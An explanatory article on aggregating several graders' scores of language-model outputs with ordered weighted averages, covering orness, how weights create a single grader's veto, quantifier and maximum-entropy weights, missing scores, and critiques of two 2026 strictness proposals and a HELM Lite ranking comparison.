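# Combining graders' scores of a model output with ordered weighted averages

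## Panels of graders and the ordered weighted average

An ordered weighted average (OWA) combines several numbers into one. It sorts the numbers from highest to lowest, multiplies each by a weight assigned to its position in the sorted list, and adds the products. Yager (1988) introduced OWAs in *On ordered weighted averaging aggregation operators in multicriteria decisionmaking* for decisions that depend on several criteria. The same problem arises when several graders score a language model's answer and someone has to decide whether the answer is good enough. In an ordinary average, high scores from graders who missed a serious fault can outweigh the low score from the one who spotted it. An OWA can put most of its weight on the lowest score, so that one objection outweighs the approvals, or reduce the weight on that score, so that one eccentric grader matters less.

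A grader is a person or model that gives an output a score or a pass/fail verdict. Scores run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) unless a source uses another scale. The pass threshold is the lowest score at which an output passes. A panel is a set of graders who score the same output separately.

### Why use more than one grader

Language models now do much of the grading of other models' answers, and two equally accurate models can make opposite mistakes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models judge answers to 600 hard exam questions, given the correct answers. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, which is a slight overstatement because the labels came largely from the judges' own consensus. On 124 questions where nearly all the judging set-ups agreed, Gemini 3.7 Flash's only errors were passing wrong answers, while GPT-5.5's were failing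 right ones.

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) split the variance of a benchmark score into its sources and showed that the part due to lenient and strict judges shrinks only when more judges take part, not when more outputs are graded. Judges can differ widely in how leniently they score. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions scored from 1 to 10, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own answers an average of 8.02, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Qwen's answers 5.99.

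Averaging over different graders helps, but the gain is limited when they make the same errors. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff combined three judges built on different models, the average deviation from human ratings fell by 37% for the sentiment of sentences and by 35% for their toxicity. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to label how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether the second contradicts the first. The models tended to go wrong on the same items. If k graders make errors with an average correlation of φ, their votes carry about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. The majority verdict did not clearly beat the best single judge on any of the three sentence datasets.

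A panel improves on a typical judge more easily than on the best one. It is still useful because the best judge is hard to identify in advance. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's toxicity task, for example, the model GLM-5.3 ranked first of ten under four combinations of prompt and scale and ninth under two others.

### The usual rules

Microsoft's *Grader*, a documentation page for the company's Vally tool for testing AI agents, offers four ways to combine a panel's scores:

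- The mean, which is the default.
- The median, or middle score, for robustness against one outlier.
- The minimum, under which any single judge can fail the output.
- A majority vote, which returns 1 if more than half the judges' scores reach the threshold and 0 otherwise, with the mean as the fallback for ties.

In the page's example, three judges give scores of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.80. The mean is 0.73, above the default threshold of 0.5. If the user raised the threshold to 0.7, the output would still pass on the mean but fail on the minimum of 0.60.

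Taking the median is closely related to majority voting. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of models in legal consultations, uses the median for its three-judge panels and describes it as "the continuous-score analogue of majority voting". If the verdicts are 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1, which matches the two judges who agree, while the mean is 0.67, which no judge gave. With any odd number of graders, the median reaches the threshold exactly when a majority of the scores do. With an even number, the vote can tie, and the tie-break may disagree with the median. For example, if the scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the vote is tied, so Vally uses the mean, 0.525, and the output passes. The median is 0.45, so the output would fail under that rule.

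A panel can also end up with an even number of judges by accident, because Vally drops any judge that times out or returns an invalid response and combines the remaining scores. Under the minimum rule, losing a judge can never lower the panel's score, and it raises the score if that judge would have given a lower score than all the others.

### The OWA and its special cases

Call the sorted scores b₁ ≥ b₂ ≥ … ≥ bₙ, so that b₁ is the highest and bₙ the lowest. The OWA is

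OWA = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

The numbers w₁ to wₙ are the order weights. None of them is negative, and they sum to one. (Some authors sort from lowest to highest, in which case the same list of weights means the opposite.)

Different order weights produce all the familiar rules. Suppose three graders give an output 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2.

| Rule | Weight on highest | Weight on middle | Weight on lowest | Result |
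|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Median | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Mean | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.60 |
| Leaning low | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.37 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

A majority vote is also an ordered weighted average if the threshold first turns each score into a 0 or a 1. With three graders, the majority vote is the median of those 0s and 1s.

Yager placed the OWA between two logical extremes, an AND that requires an option to satisfy every criterion and an OR that requires it to satisfy at least one. For a panel, AND corresponds to the minimum score and OR to the maximum. In the early 1990s, Yager's *A Non-Numeric Approach to Multi-Criteria/Multi-Expert Aggregation Based on Approximate Reasoning* applied this idea to experts who rate project proposals on a seven-step scale from "none" to "perfect". The decision maker first states how many experts must support a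 proposal. If at least m must, the procedure returns the m-th highest rating, as does an OWA with all its weight on position m.

An OWA with weights between the minimum and the maximum can break ties that either extreme would produce. In *Modelling Cyber-Security Experts' Decision Making Processes using Aggregation Operators*, Miller, Wagner and colleagues (2016) wanted to rank attacks on a computer system by difficulty, using experts' ratings of the security components each attack had to get past. The experts suspected that an attack's difficulty depends largely on its hardest component, so the researchers first tried the maximum. Many attacks tied because several included the same hard component. An OWA with extra weight on the highest ratings and some weight on lower ones could separate them. In grading, the minimum can also produce ties. An output with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 ties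 with one that got 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2.

### Orness: one number for how strict the weights are

A list of weights is awkward to compare with another list, so the literature summarises it by its orness, a number from 0 (only the lowest score counts) to 1 (only the highest counts):

orness = [(n − 1)w₁ + (n − 2)w₂ + … + 1·wₙ₋₁ + 0·wₙ] / (n − 1)

With three graders, orness is w₁ + w₂/2, so the "leaning low" weights in the table have an orness of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Orness is also the OWA's result when the scores are evenly spaced from 1 down to 0, which for three graders means 1, 0.5 and 0. *Position* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) applies the OWA to evaluations of language models and uses one minus orness as a "pessimism" parameter, so the "leaning low" weights have a pessimism of 0.8.

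Orness does not determine the weights, though. The mean and the median both have an orness of 0.5, yet they give 0.60 and 0.70 on the panel above. At an orness of 0.2, the weights (0.2, 0, 0.8) give 0.34 and the weights (0, 0.4, 0.6) give 0.40, and a threshold could easily fall between the two. Someone who sets only the orness therefore needs a further rule to choose the weights. *Matrix Aggregation Operators* (2026) describes a common one, which is to take the weights with maximum entropy, meaning the most even spread that the chosen orness allows. At an orness of 0.5, this rule gives the mean. The weight on the low positions that would create a veto has to be calculated separately, and it also depends on the threshold.

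### What every OWA guarantees, and the need for one scale

Fodor, Marichal and Roubens, in *Characterization of Some Aggregation Functions Arising from Multicriteria Decision Making Problems*, list the properties that all OWAs share. The result always lies between the lowest and highest scores, so if every grader gives the same score, the result is that score. Raising one grader's score never lowers the result, and swapping scores among the graders doesn't change it.

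An OWA generally can't be computed reliably in stages, say by combining two graders' scores first and then combining the result with a third's, so whoever runs the panel needs to keep every individual score. Even the plain mean has this problem. Averaging 0.9 and 0.7 gives 0.8, and averaging that with 0.2 gives 0.5, but the mean of all three scores is 0.6.

Rescaling every score in the same way also rescales an ordered weighted average in that way, so it makes no real difference whether a panel scores from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 10. This fails if only some graders change scale. Suppose the third grader above scores from 0 to 10 and reports its 0.2 as a 2. The sorted list is now 2, 0.9, 0.7, with the harshest grader's score at the top, and the minimum rule returns 0.7, which ignores that grader's objection.

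Differences between rating scales can bias scores even after conversion to a common range. Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked judges for toxicity ratings on several scales and converted them all to a range from 1 to 7. The converted ratings from judges who had used a scale from −3 to 3 averaged 0.31 points above the human ratings, probably because the judges read zero as "neutral" and not as the midpoint. An OWA is more exposed to such shifts than a mean. A shift in one grader's scores moves a mean by a fixed fraction of the shift, but in an OWA it can also change which grader's score is lowest and therefore gets the largest weight.

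### Order weights are not grader weights

"Weighted average" usually means an average whose weights belong to particular sources. Microsoft's *Scoring*, a page in the Vally documentation, gives an example with two automatic checks on an agent's work. A check that a file exists has weight 1.0, and a check on the output's content has weight 0.5. If the first scores 1 and the second 0, the weighted average is 1.0 / 1.5 = 0.67. If the scores are reversed, it is 0.33. An OWA with order weights of 2/3 for the higher score and 1/3 for the lower gives 0.67 in both cases, because its weights don't depend on which check produced which score.

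Torra (1997), in *The Weighted OWA Operator*, points out that ignoring which source gave which score means treating all sources as equally reliable. That is a strong assumption for a panel of graders. Suppose the third grader gave its 0.2 because it found an invented citation that the other two missed. The OWA's result would be the same if that grader gave nearly every output 0.2, or if a software fault had produced the number. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from other outputs, in particular how often the grader fails bad ones and how often it fails good ones.

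Order weights can also protect against a broken source if they give the extreme values little or no weight. In *An analysis of some functions that generalizes weighted means and OWA operators*, Llamazares describes four equally good sensors that read 10, 2, 2 and 2 because the first has broken. An OWA that ignores the highest and lowest readings and averages the middle two returns 2, whereas the mean is 4 and the maximum is 10.

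To remedy this, several researchers have tried using both kinds of weight together. Broomell and Wagner (2023), in *The Joint Weighted Average (JWA) Operator*, multiply each source's own weight by the weight of its position and rescale the products to sum to one. In their example, three experts estimate how much of a product to make as 90, 50 and 10. Weighting the experts by track record (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) gives 70. Order weights chosen to avoid making too little (0.45, 0.5 and 0.05) give 66. The joint weights give about 75, higher than either, because the lowest estimate came from the least trusted expert, so both of its weights are low.

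This multiplication breaks one of the guarantees above, because raising one score can lower the combined value. Llamazares had already examined it and found a case in which one sensor's reading rises from 5.8 to 10 and the combined value falls from 5.57 to 5.5. The higher reading moves the most trusted sensor into the top position, where its order weight is zero. Broomell and Wagner accept this because they think the weights should change when the order changes. That may be reasonable for production estimates, but it is harder to defend for a panel, where a grader could lower an output's combined score by giving it a higher score. The other combinations that Llamazares tested also had faults (one turned four readings of 10 into an 8), and Llamazares concludes that none is "fully convincing".

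### Calibration

A combined score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance that the output is good only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of outputs scored 0.8 are in fact good, and likewise for every other score. To check this, someone collects outputs that scored around 0.8 and uses a better method to count how many are good. If 80 out of 100 are good, the score is calibrated at that point, but if only 55 are, it is too high.

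Calibration is different from ranking. Halving every score from a calibrated grader keeps the outputs in the same order, but the scores no longer match the frequencies. Order weights that emphasize the lowest score can also make the combined score miscalibrated, even when each grader is calibrated on its own. Many scores were also never probabilities. The 0.73 in Vally's example is the average of three ratings originally given on a scale from 1 to 5.

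Agreement among the graders does not guarantee that they are right either. In one of the datasets that Kohli used, all nine models gave the same label on 319 of 1,000 items. Those labels matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time, but treating the share of votes as a probability would put their chance of being right at 100%.

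## A five-grader panel worked through: how weights create a veto

Suppose five graders score an answer 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.20, and the pass threshold is 0.5. The answer passes under the mean (0.73) and the median (0.85) but fails under the minimum (0.20).

Now take an OWA with order weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60, running from the highest score to the lowest:

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.455

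The answer fails, although four of the five graders gave it 0.80 or more. The orness of these weights is (4 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.20) / 4 = 0.1875, so their pessimism is 0.8125. If the fifth grader had also given 0.80, the result would have been 0.815. Lowering that grader's score from 0.80 to 0.20 reduces the result by 0.36 under the OWA and by only 0.12 under the mean.

### When one low score forces a fail

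This answer failed partly because the other four scores were good but not perfect. A grader has a veto only if it can make an output fail whatever scores the others give. To test for a veto, we can assume that all the other graders give the best possible score.

Call the weight on the lowest score the last weight, w. One grader gives s and all the others give 1. The others' scores then carry a total weight of 1 − w, and the result is

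(1 − w) × 1 + w × s = 1 − w(1 − s)

This is the highest OWA a panel containing a score of s can have, because the other scores are already at the top of the scale and lowering any of them can't raise the OWA.

If the lowest score, s, is zero, the panel's score can be at most 1 − w, where w is the weight on the lowest score. With a pass threshold of t, a single zero therefore guarantees a fail exactly when w is greater than 1 − t. In the example, w is 0.60, so a panel with one zero can score at most 0.40, and a single zero is a veto at any threshold above that.

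A score of 0.20 caps the result at 1 − 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.52, which is above the threshold of 0.5. The answer failed, but the fifth grader did not have a veto, because four perfect scores from the others would have let it pass. To be sure of blocking an output, a grader has to score it below 1 − (1 − t)/w, which is 0.167 for t = 0.5 and w = 0.60.

This cut-off rises quickly with the threshold. The table gives the score below which a single grader forces a fail.

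| Pass threshold | Last weight 0.60 | Mean of five graders | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | no veto | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | no veto | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | no veto | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | no veto | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.9 |

Even the plain mean creates a veto if the threshold is high enough. With five graders and a threshold of 0.9, a single score below 0.5 fails the output, whatever the other four graders give. Someone who raises the threshold to demand better answers also strengthens every grader's veto, perhaps without meaning to.

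The cut-off only matters if graders give scores that low. A grader that never goes below 0.3 has no veto at a threshold of 0.5 under these weights, however bad the output is. But the other graders rarely all give 1, so in practice a low score often blocks an output even when it is too high to be a strict veto. With the four approving scores in the example, the result is 0.335 + 0.60s, where s is the fifth grader's score, so the output fails if s is below 0.275.

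### Outweighing the others, forcing a fail and absolute vetoes

A last weight above one half makes the lowest score count for more than all the others combined. Suppose the fifth grader lowers its score by 0.10 and the other four each raise theirs by 0.10. The mean rises from 0.73 to 0.79, but the OWA falls from 0.455 to 0.435 because the weight on the falling score is 0.60 and the combined weight on the rising ones is only 0.40.

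A last weight above 0.5 is equivalent to a veto only when the threshold is 0.5. If the threshold is 0.3, a last weight of 0.60 gives nobody a veto, since four 1s and a zero still score 0.40. If the threshold is 0.9, a last weight of 0.20 is enough for a veto, since the same grades score 0.80.

Marichal's *k-intolerant capacities and Choquet integrals* uses a stricter definition with no threshold. A grader has a veto if the combined score can never be higher than that grader's own score. The minimum is the only OWA that satisfies this. If the grader gives s and everyone else gives 1, the definition requires 1 − w(1 − s) ≤ s, which rearranges to (1 − w)(1 − s) ≤ 0. For any s below 1, that is possible only if w, the weight on the lowest score, is 1.

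Some rules that look milder also turn out to require the minimum. One of Marichal's examples concerns students' marks out of 20. Suppose a school decides that a student whose lowest mark is under 18 must have an overall mark under 18. Marichal's result covers Choquet integrals, a family of averages that includes every OWA, and within that family only the minimum obeys the school's rule. A single type of case can settle the matter too. If a student with 11 in any one course and 12 in all the others always gets 11 overall, the school is using the minimum. (Marichal extends the definition to vetoes that need several low scores.)

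With graded scores and the same threshold t for graders and panel, the minimum is the only OWA that makes every grader's fail final, so a more balanced average can't do it. If the threshold is 0.7 and the last weight is 0.60, a grader who gives 0.60 has failed the output, but the panel can still pass it if the other scores are high enough. The simplest fix is probably a separate check that rejects any output with a score below the threshold, with the OWA used only to rank the rest. If graders give only pass/fail verdicts, this check isn't needed, because every fail is a zero and any last weight above 1 − t makes it final.

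### Choosing the weights by hand

A designer can calculate the last weight from the veto they want. If the threshold is 0.7 and any score below 0.5 should fail the output, the last weight must be at least (1 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.60, the value used in the example.

How the remaining 0.40 is distributed determines how much a second objection matters. If the fourth grader also gives 0.20, the result under the example weights falls from 0.455 to 0.335. If each of the top four positions had a weight of 0.10 instead, it would fall from 0.465 to 0.405. The designer has to decide whether a second low score is important new evidence or mostly repeats the first, which is more likely when graders' errors are correlated.

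Ready-made lists of weights save this work, but it is easy to miss how they set the veto. *Fuzzy granular approximation classifier* (2022) uses OWAs as a "softer" minimum. In one of its options, the weights rise in equal steps, and position i gets 2i/(n(n + 1)). For five graders the weights are about 0.07, 0.13, 0.20, 0.27 and 0.33, and the example panel scores 0.63. The orness is one third for a panel of any size, but the last weight is 2/(n + 1), so it falls from 0.50 with three graders to 0.20 with nine. At a threshold of 0.6, a single zero is therefore a veto in the panel of three but not in the panel of nine.

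### Weights from a quantifier function

Another approach is to say how much support an output needs and derive the weights from that. In the procedure for project proposals described earlier, Yager asks the decision maker how satisfied they would be to select a proposal that i of the experts support. The numerical version is a function Q(r), where r is the share of graders in favour. It starts at Q(0) = 0, ends at Q(1) = 1 and never decreases. As García-Zamora, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *OWA Operators in Large-Scale Group Decision-Making*, set out, the weights are

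wᵢ = Q(i/n) − Q((i − 1)/n)

Each position's weight is the extra satisfaction that one more supporter adds. Q is called a quantifier because it can represent expressions such as "most" or "at least half".

Take Q(r) = r³ and five graders. The values of Q at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 are 0.008, 0.064, 0.216, 0.512 and 1. The differences between successive values, starting from zero, give weights of 0.008, 0.056, 0.152, 0.296 and 0.488. The example panel then scores

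0.008 × 0.90 + 0.056 × 0.90 + 0.152 × 0.85 + 0.296 × 0.80 + 0.488 × 0.20 = 0.521

so the answer narrowly passes at 0.5.

When graders give pass/fail verdicts, an output that k of n graders pass gets a combined score of exactly Q(k/n). Under the cubic function, a 4–1 vote scores 0.512 and a 3–2 vote scores 0.216. A designer who finds order weights unintuitive can instead decide what each split vote should score, then take the differences between successive scores to get the weights. Each grader has a veto, meaning a lone zero forces a fail, exactly when Q((n − 1)/n) is below the threshold. Here that value is 0.512, so at a threshold of 0.5 the cubic function does not quite give each grader a veto.

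A common alternative is the linear quantifier, which is 0 up to a share α, rises in a straight line to 1 at a share β and stays there. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, the weights are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the panel scores 0.57. García-Zamora and colleagues list two drawbacks of linear quantifiers for building consensus: the quantifiers ignore the most extreme opinions, and their orness differs from 0.5 unless α + β = 1. The second isn't a drawback for a panel that is meant to be pessimistic, but the first can be serious if β is too low. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, a five-grader panel drops its highest and lowest scores, so the objection in the example has no effect on the panel's score.

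García-Zamora and colleagues prefer functions that put more weight on the middle scores but keep some on the extremes. One of them, 3r² − 2r³, gives the lowest score a weight of 0.104 and the panel a combined score of 0.788. This function would suit someone who expects a lone low score to be a mistake.

### Orness does not determine the veto

The mean and the median both have an orness of 0.5. So does the midrange, which averages the highest and lowest scores and ignores the rest. For five graders, its orness is 4 × 0.5 / 4 = 0.5.

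Orness does not determine whether a single grader has a veto. The mean, median and midrange all have orness 0.5, but they give the example panel scores of 0.73, 0.85 and 0.55. Their weights on the lowest grade are 0.2, 0 and 0.5. At a threshold of 0.6, a single zero is therefore a veto only under the midrange, where the panel can score at most 0.5 even if the other four graders give full marks.

The midrange is stricter than the mean when one grader dislikes an output the others like, and more lenient when one grader likes an output the others dislike. *On the Complete Lattice Structure of Ordered Functional Weighted Averaging Operators* (2025) compares the two rules on panels of five graders. If one grader gives 0 and the rest give 1, the midrange is 0.5 and the mean is 0.8. If one gives 1 and the rest give 0, the midrange is still 0.5 but the mean is 0.2.

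The reason is that orness records only the average position of the weight. In *Maximum Entropy Ordered Weighted Averaging in the binomial decomposition framework*, Bortot, Marques Pereira and Stamatopoulou describe shifts of weight that leave orness unchanged. One such shift takes weight from one position and gives half to the position above and half to the position below. These shifts need at least three graders. With two, orness equals the weight on the higher score, so it determines both weights.

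Orness, written Ω, still limits the last weight. The last weight is largest when all the remaining weight is on the highest score, which gives 1 − Ω. It is smallest when the remaining weight is on the second-lowest score, which gives 1 − (n − 1)Ω, or zero if that is negative. At the example's orness of 0.1875, the last weight can be anything from 0.25 to 0.8125, and the same five scores can produce anything from 0.65 down to 0.33. For five graders and a threshold of 0.5, a lone zero is always a veto if orness is below 0.125 and never one if orness is 0.5 or more. Between those values, whether it is a veto depends on the last weight.

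A "veto index" can mislead for the same reason. Marichal proposes an index from 0 to 1 for each criterion and shows that its average over the criteria is one minus the orness. Since an OWA treats all graders alike, each grader's index equals the pessimism. The median therefore has an index of 0.5, the same as the mean, even though under the median one zero cannot block an output that all the other graders scored above the threshold. The index measures how far one grader's zero pulls down the result on average when the other scores are random.

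### Maximum entropy and other ways to fill in the weights

O'Hagan introduced the maximum-entropy method, which picks the most even weights for a given orness. It measures evenness by entropy, −(w₁ ln w₁ + … + wₙ ln wₙ), which is largest when all the weights are equal.

In the solution, each weight is a fixed multiple, q, of the one before it. For five graders, the weights are 1, q, q², q³ and q⁴, each divided by the sum of all five, with q chosen to give the required orness. An orness of 0.1875 requires q to be about 2.17. The weights are then about 0.025, 0.054, 0.117, 0.254 and 0.550, and the example panel scores 0.484.

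Bortot and colleagues show that the method makes every weight positive unless the orness is exactly 0 or 1, so between those values it never completely ignores a grader. *On stability of maximal entropy OWA operator weights* (2022) proves that each orness has only one solution and that the weights change continuously with the orness, so a small adjustment cannot abruptly change the strength of the veto. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) contrasts the method with the Hurwicz criterion, which mixes only the minimum and the maximum and so gives the midrange at an orness of 0.5, where the method gives the mean.

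Evenness can also be measured in other ways. *Simplifying the minimax disparity model for determining OWA weights in large-scale problems* (2018) builds on a rule that Wang and Parkan proposed in 2005, which makes the largest difference between neighbouring weights as small as possible. At an orness of 0.1875, this rule gives weights of 0, 0.025, 0.175, 0.325 and 0.475, and a panel score of 0.526. With a threshold of 0.5, the answer passes under these weights but fails under the maximum-entropy weights. Both rules are reasonable ways to spread weight evenly, but neither is based on whether a lone critic should be able to block an output.

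The next table lists the weights so far. The last column gives the highest score an output can get if one grader gives it a zero. A zero is a veto whenever the threshold is above that score.

| Rule | Weights, highest score to lowest | Orness | Example panel | Cap with one zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.850 | 1.000 |
| Mean | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.730 | 0.800 |
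| Equal steps | 0.07, 0.13, 0.20, 0.27, 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.630 | 0.667 |
| Linear quantifier, 0.5 to 1 | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.570 | 0.600 |
| Midrange | 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| Minimax disparity | 0, 0.025, 0.175, 0.325, 0.475 | 0.1875 | 0.526 | 0.525 |
| Cubic quantifier | 0.008, 0.056, 0.152, 0.296, 0.488 | 0.20 | 0.521 | 0.512 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.025, 0.054, 0.117, 0.254, 0.550 | 0.1875 | 0.484 | 0.450 |
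| By hand | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.1875 | 0.455 | 0.400 |
| Minimum | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.00 | 0.200 | 0.000 |

### Fitting the weights to labelled outputs

If a more reliable check has already labelled some outputs, the order weights can be fitted to those labels. In *A Comparison of Active Set Method and Genetic Algorithm Approaches*, Nettleton and Torra (2001) look for the weights that minimise the sum of squared differences between the OWA's results and the desired ones.

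The test case for the OWA has only five examples, each with four scores and a target. An exact optimisation method found weights of 0.103, 0, 0.229 and 0.668, with a total squared error of 0.0013. Filev and Yager had earlier stopped a slower method after 150 steps and got 0.08, 0.11, 0.14 and 0.67, with an error of 0.0022. The last weight is almost the same in both solutions, but the second is 0 in one and 0.11 in the other. A genetic algorithm, which improves a population of random guesses, found 0.09, 0.01, 0.31 and 0.59. With a threshold of 0.4, a lone zero would be a veto under the first two solutions but not under the third, where the other three scores can still bring the result up to 0.41. Five examples are too few to settle whether a lone zero should be a veto.

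Suppose 200 outputs each received four passes and one fail from a panel of five graders, and the better check found that 130 of them were bad. If the share of good outputs rises with the number of passes, the fit sets the combined score for a 4–1 vote to the share that were good, 0.35, so the last weight is 0.65. If only 60 had been bad, the last weight would have been 0.30, and a lone fail would no longer be a veto at a threshold of 0.5. The more often lone fails are mistaken, the smaller the last weight becomes. Outputs with exactly one fail may be rare, so a labelled set has to be large or deliberately include them.

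Squared error also penalizes a score that is too high the same as one that is too low by the same amount. If passing a bad output is much worse than failing a good one, the designer should either give bad outputs more weight in the fit or set a higher threshold afterwards.

*Learning weights in the generalized OWA operators* (Beliakov, 2005) also covers more flexible OWAs that raise the scores to a power before averaging them. *Learning to Aggregate* (Melnikov and Hüllermeier, 2019) handles data that contain only overall evaluations, such as ratings of whole playlists, by learning the scores of the individual parts together with the order weights.

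The weights can also depend on who gave which score. *On the Complete Lattice Structure of Ordered Functional Weighted Averaging Operators* gives an example with performance readings from seven inverters in a solar power plant. One expert would drop the two highest and two lowest readings and average the other three. A second expert knows that two particular inverters are very reliable when their readings are low, and so would keep the lowest readings in the average whenever both of those inverters are below 0.4. A panel could do the same for graders whose objections have usually proved right. However, such a rule is no longer an ordinary OWA, and without extra conditions a higher score from one grader might lower the combined result.

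### Adding a grader or losing a score

A quantifier supplies weights for any number of graders, whereas a list of five weights works only for a panel of five. The strength of the veto still changes with the size of the panel. Under the cubic function, the highest possible result when one grader gives zero is 0.422 for four graders, 0.512 for five and 0.579 for six. At a threshold of 0.5, a single zero is therefore a veto in a panel of four but not in a panel of five. If a sixth grader joined the example panel and gave 0.90, the result would rise from 0.521 to 0.568.

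Weight-generating functions fitted to data behave the same way. A 2021 article in IEEE Systems, Man and Cybernetics Magazine describes how to learn such a function when the number of inputs varies, by fitting the coefficients of a polynomial or a spline (a curve made of joined polynomial pieces). To keep the veto equally strong as the panel grows, the designer can instead fix the last weight at 0.60 and spread the remaining 0.40 over the other positions. Each added grader can then also block an output, rightly or wrongly.

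Nettleton and Torra discuss handling a missing score by filling in an average value or by leaving the score out and rescaling the remaining weights. They chose the second because averages are unreliable in small data sets. Rescaling is straightforward for a weighted mean, since each weight belongs to a source and the missing source's weight can be dropped. It is harder for an OWA because the weights belong to positions, and we don't know which position the missing score would have had.

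The choice of which weight to delete can determine whether the output passes. Suppose one of the two graders who gave 0.90 times out, leaving scores of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.20. If the designer deletes the first of the five hand-picked weights and rescales the rest, the result is 0.43, which fails at a threshold of 0.5. Deleting the last weight instead gives 0.52, which passes.

A safer approach is to calculate the result twice, with the missing score set first to 0 and then to 1. Because raising a score never lowers an OWA, the full panel's result must lie between the two. When a 0.90 is missing, the limits are 0.21 and 0.46, so the answer fails whatever the missing score would have been. When the 0.20 is missing, the limits are 0.335 and 0.835, so the missing score decides the verdict and it is sensible to run the grader again.

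## Two proposals that make strictness a stated setting

Anyone who averages scores chooses how strict to be, usually without saying so. Two proposals from 2026 would have evaluators state that choice as a number. Gilda and Gilda use the pessimism of an OWA, while Meshkov (2026), in *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation*, uses the "temperature" of another family of averages. Neither proposal includes a test on a panel of graders. Gilda and Gilda combine a model's results on different benchmark dimensions, and Meshkov combines one judge's verdicts on the separate statements in an answer.

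### A declared level of pessimism

Gilda and Gilda imagine a model that scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.41 for factuality, 0.95 for fluency and 0.88 for coherence. The mean is 0.79 and the minimum is 0.41. Someone who looked only at the mean might deploy a model that often gets facts wrong. Gilda and Gilda call it "trust inflation" when a combined score inspires more confidence than the weakest piece of evidence supports. They want evaluators to report how pessimistic every combined score is, on a scale where 0 is the maximum, 0.5 is the mean and 1 is the minimum. They accept that the mean is sometimes the right choice and object only to using it as a default without saying so.

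How pessimistic to be depends on how the dimensions relate. Two dimensions are serial if failure on one undermines the meaning of the other, as when a coherent answer is false or a helpful one suggests committing a crime. They are parallel if they can fail independently, like performance in English and in Spanish. Gilda and Gilda recommend the minimum as the default for serial dimensions and, for parallel ones, a probabilistic combination that gives credit for additional evidence. By this rule, a panel with one grader checking facts and another checking safety would be serial.

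They also offer a mathematical argument for the minimum based on t-norms, which are operations that extend the logical AND to numbers between 0 and 1. The minimum is the only continuous t-norm that returns the same score when it combines a score with itself. Multiplication, another t-norm, turns 0.8 and 0.8 into 0.64. But every OWA has this property, including the mean, so the argument supports the minimum only if one has already decided that the scores should combine like an AND, which is the serial case.

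The proposal also caps each score according to the type of evidence. The cap is 0.70 for language-model judges and crowd workers, 0.85 for structured rubrics and automatic metrics, 0.95 for controlled human evaluations and 1 for mathematical proofs. Under the minimum rule, one language-model judge would limit the whole evaluation to 0.70, so nothing could pass a threshold of 0.8. The caps mix up how good an output is with how far its score can be trusted, since an excellent answer graded by a language model would get the same 0.70 as a mediocre answer that deserved it.

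### The HELM Lite comparison

To show that the choice of rule matters, Gilda and Gilda ranked 54 models by mean score and again by lowest score on HELM Lite, a Stanford leaderboard whose ten scenarios include maths problems, medical exam questions, legal tasks and translation. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order, but no model was in the top five of both, and one model moved 21 places. The correlation can be high even when the top of the ranking changes this much, because it also reflects the many easy comparisons between strong and weak models.

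Much of this result may come from the way HELM Lite scores translation, so it may be a weaker case against the mean than it looks. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (Hasan, Babar and colleagues, 2025) lists the best score on each scenario as of May 1, 2025. The best translation score was 0.262. The next-lowest of the ten best scores was 0.502, for answering factual questions without a reference text, and the other eight were between 0.757 and 0.972. No model's lowest score could therefore exceed 0.262, and any model that scored above that on the other nine scenarios had translation as its lowest. Among strong models, ranking by the minimum thus comes close to ranking by translation alone.

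Translation scores are low because the metric, BLEU-4, counts the sequences of up to four words that a translation shares with a reference translation. A good translation in different words can get a low score, so a BLEU score of 0.26 is not comparable to answering 26% of exam questions correctly. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) introduced the leaderboard in *HELM Lite* and advised readers to take the translation result "with a grain of salt". The model Palmyra X V3 led on translation then, and it still led in May 2025, when newer models had the best scores on all nine other scenarios. Palmyra may be an unusually good translator, but the scoring is another plausible explanation. Liang, Mai and colleagues note that chatty models sometimes lose points for giving a correct answer in the wrong format.

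The mean is less affected by this problem, and by a shift in one grader's scale. If a different metric raised every translation score by 0.5, the ranking by mean would stay the same, but the ranking by minimum could change completely.

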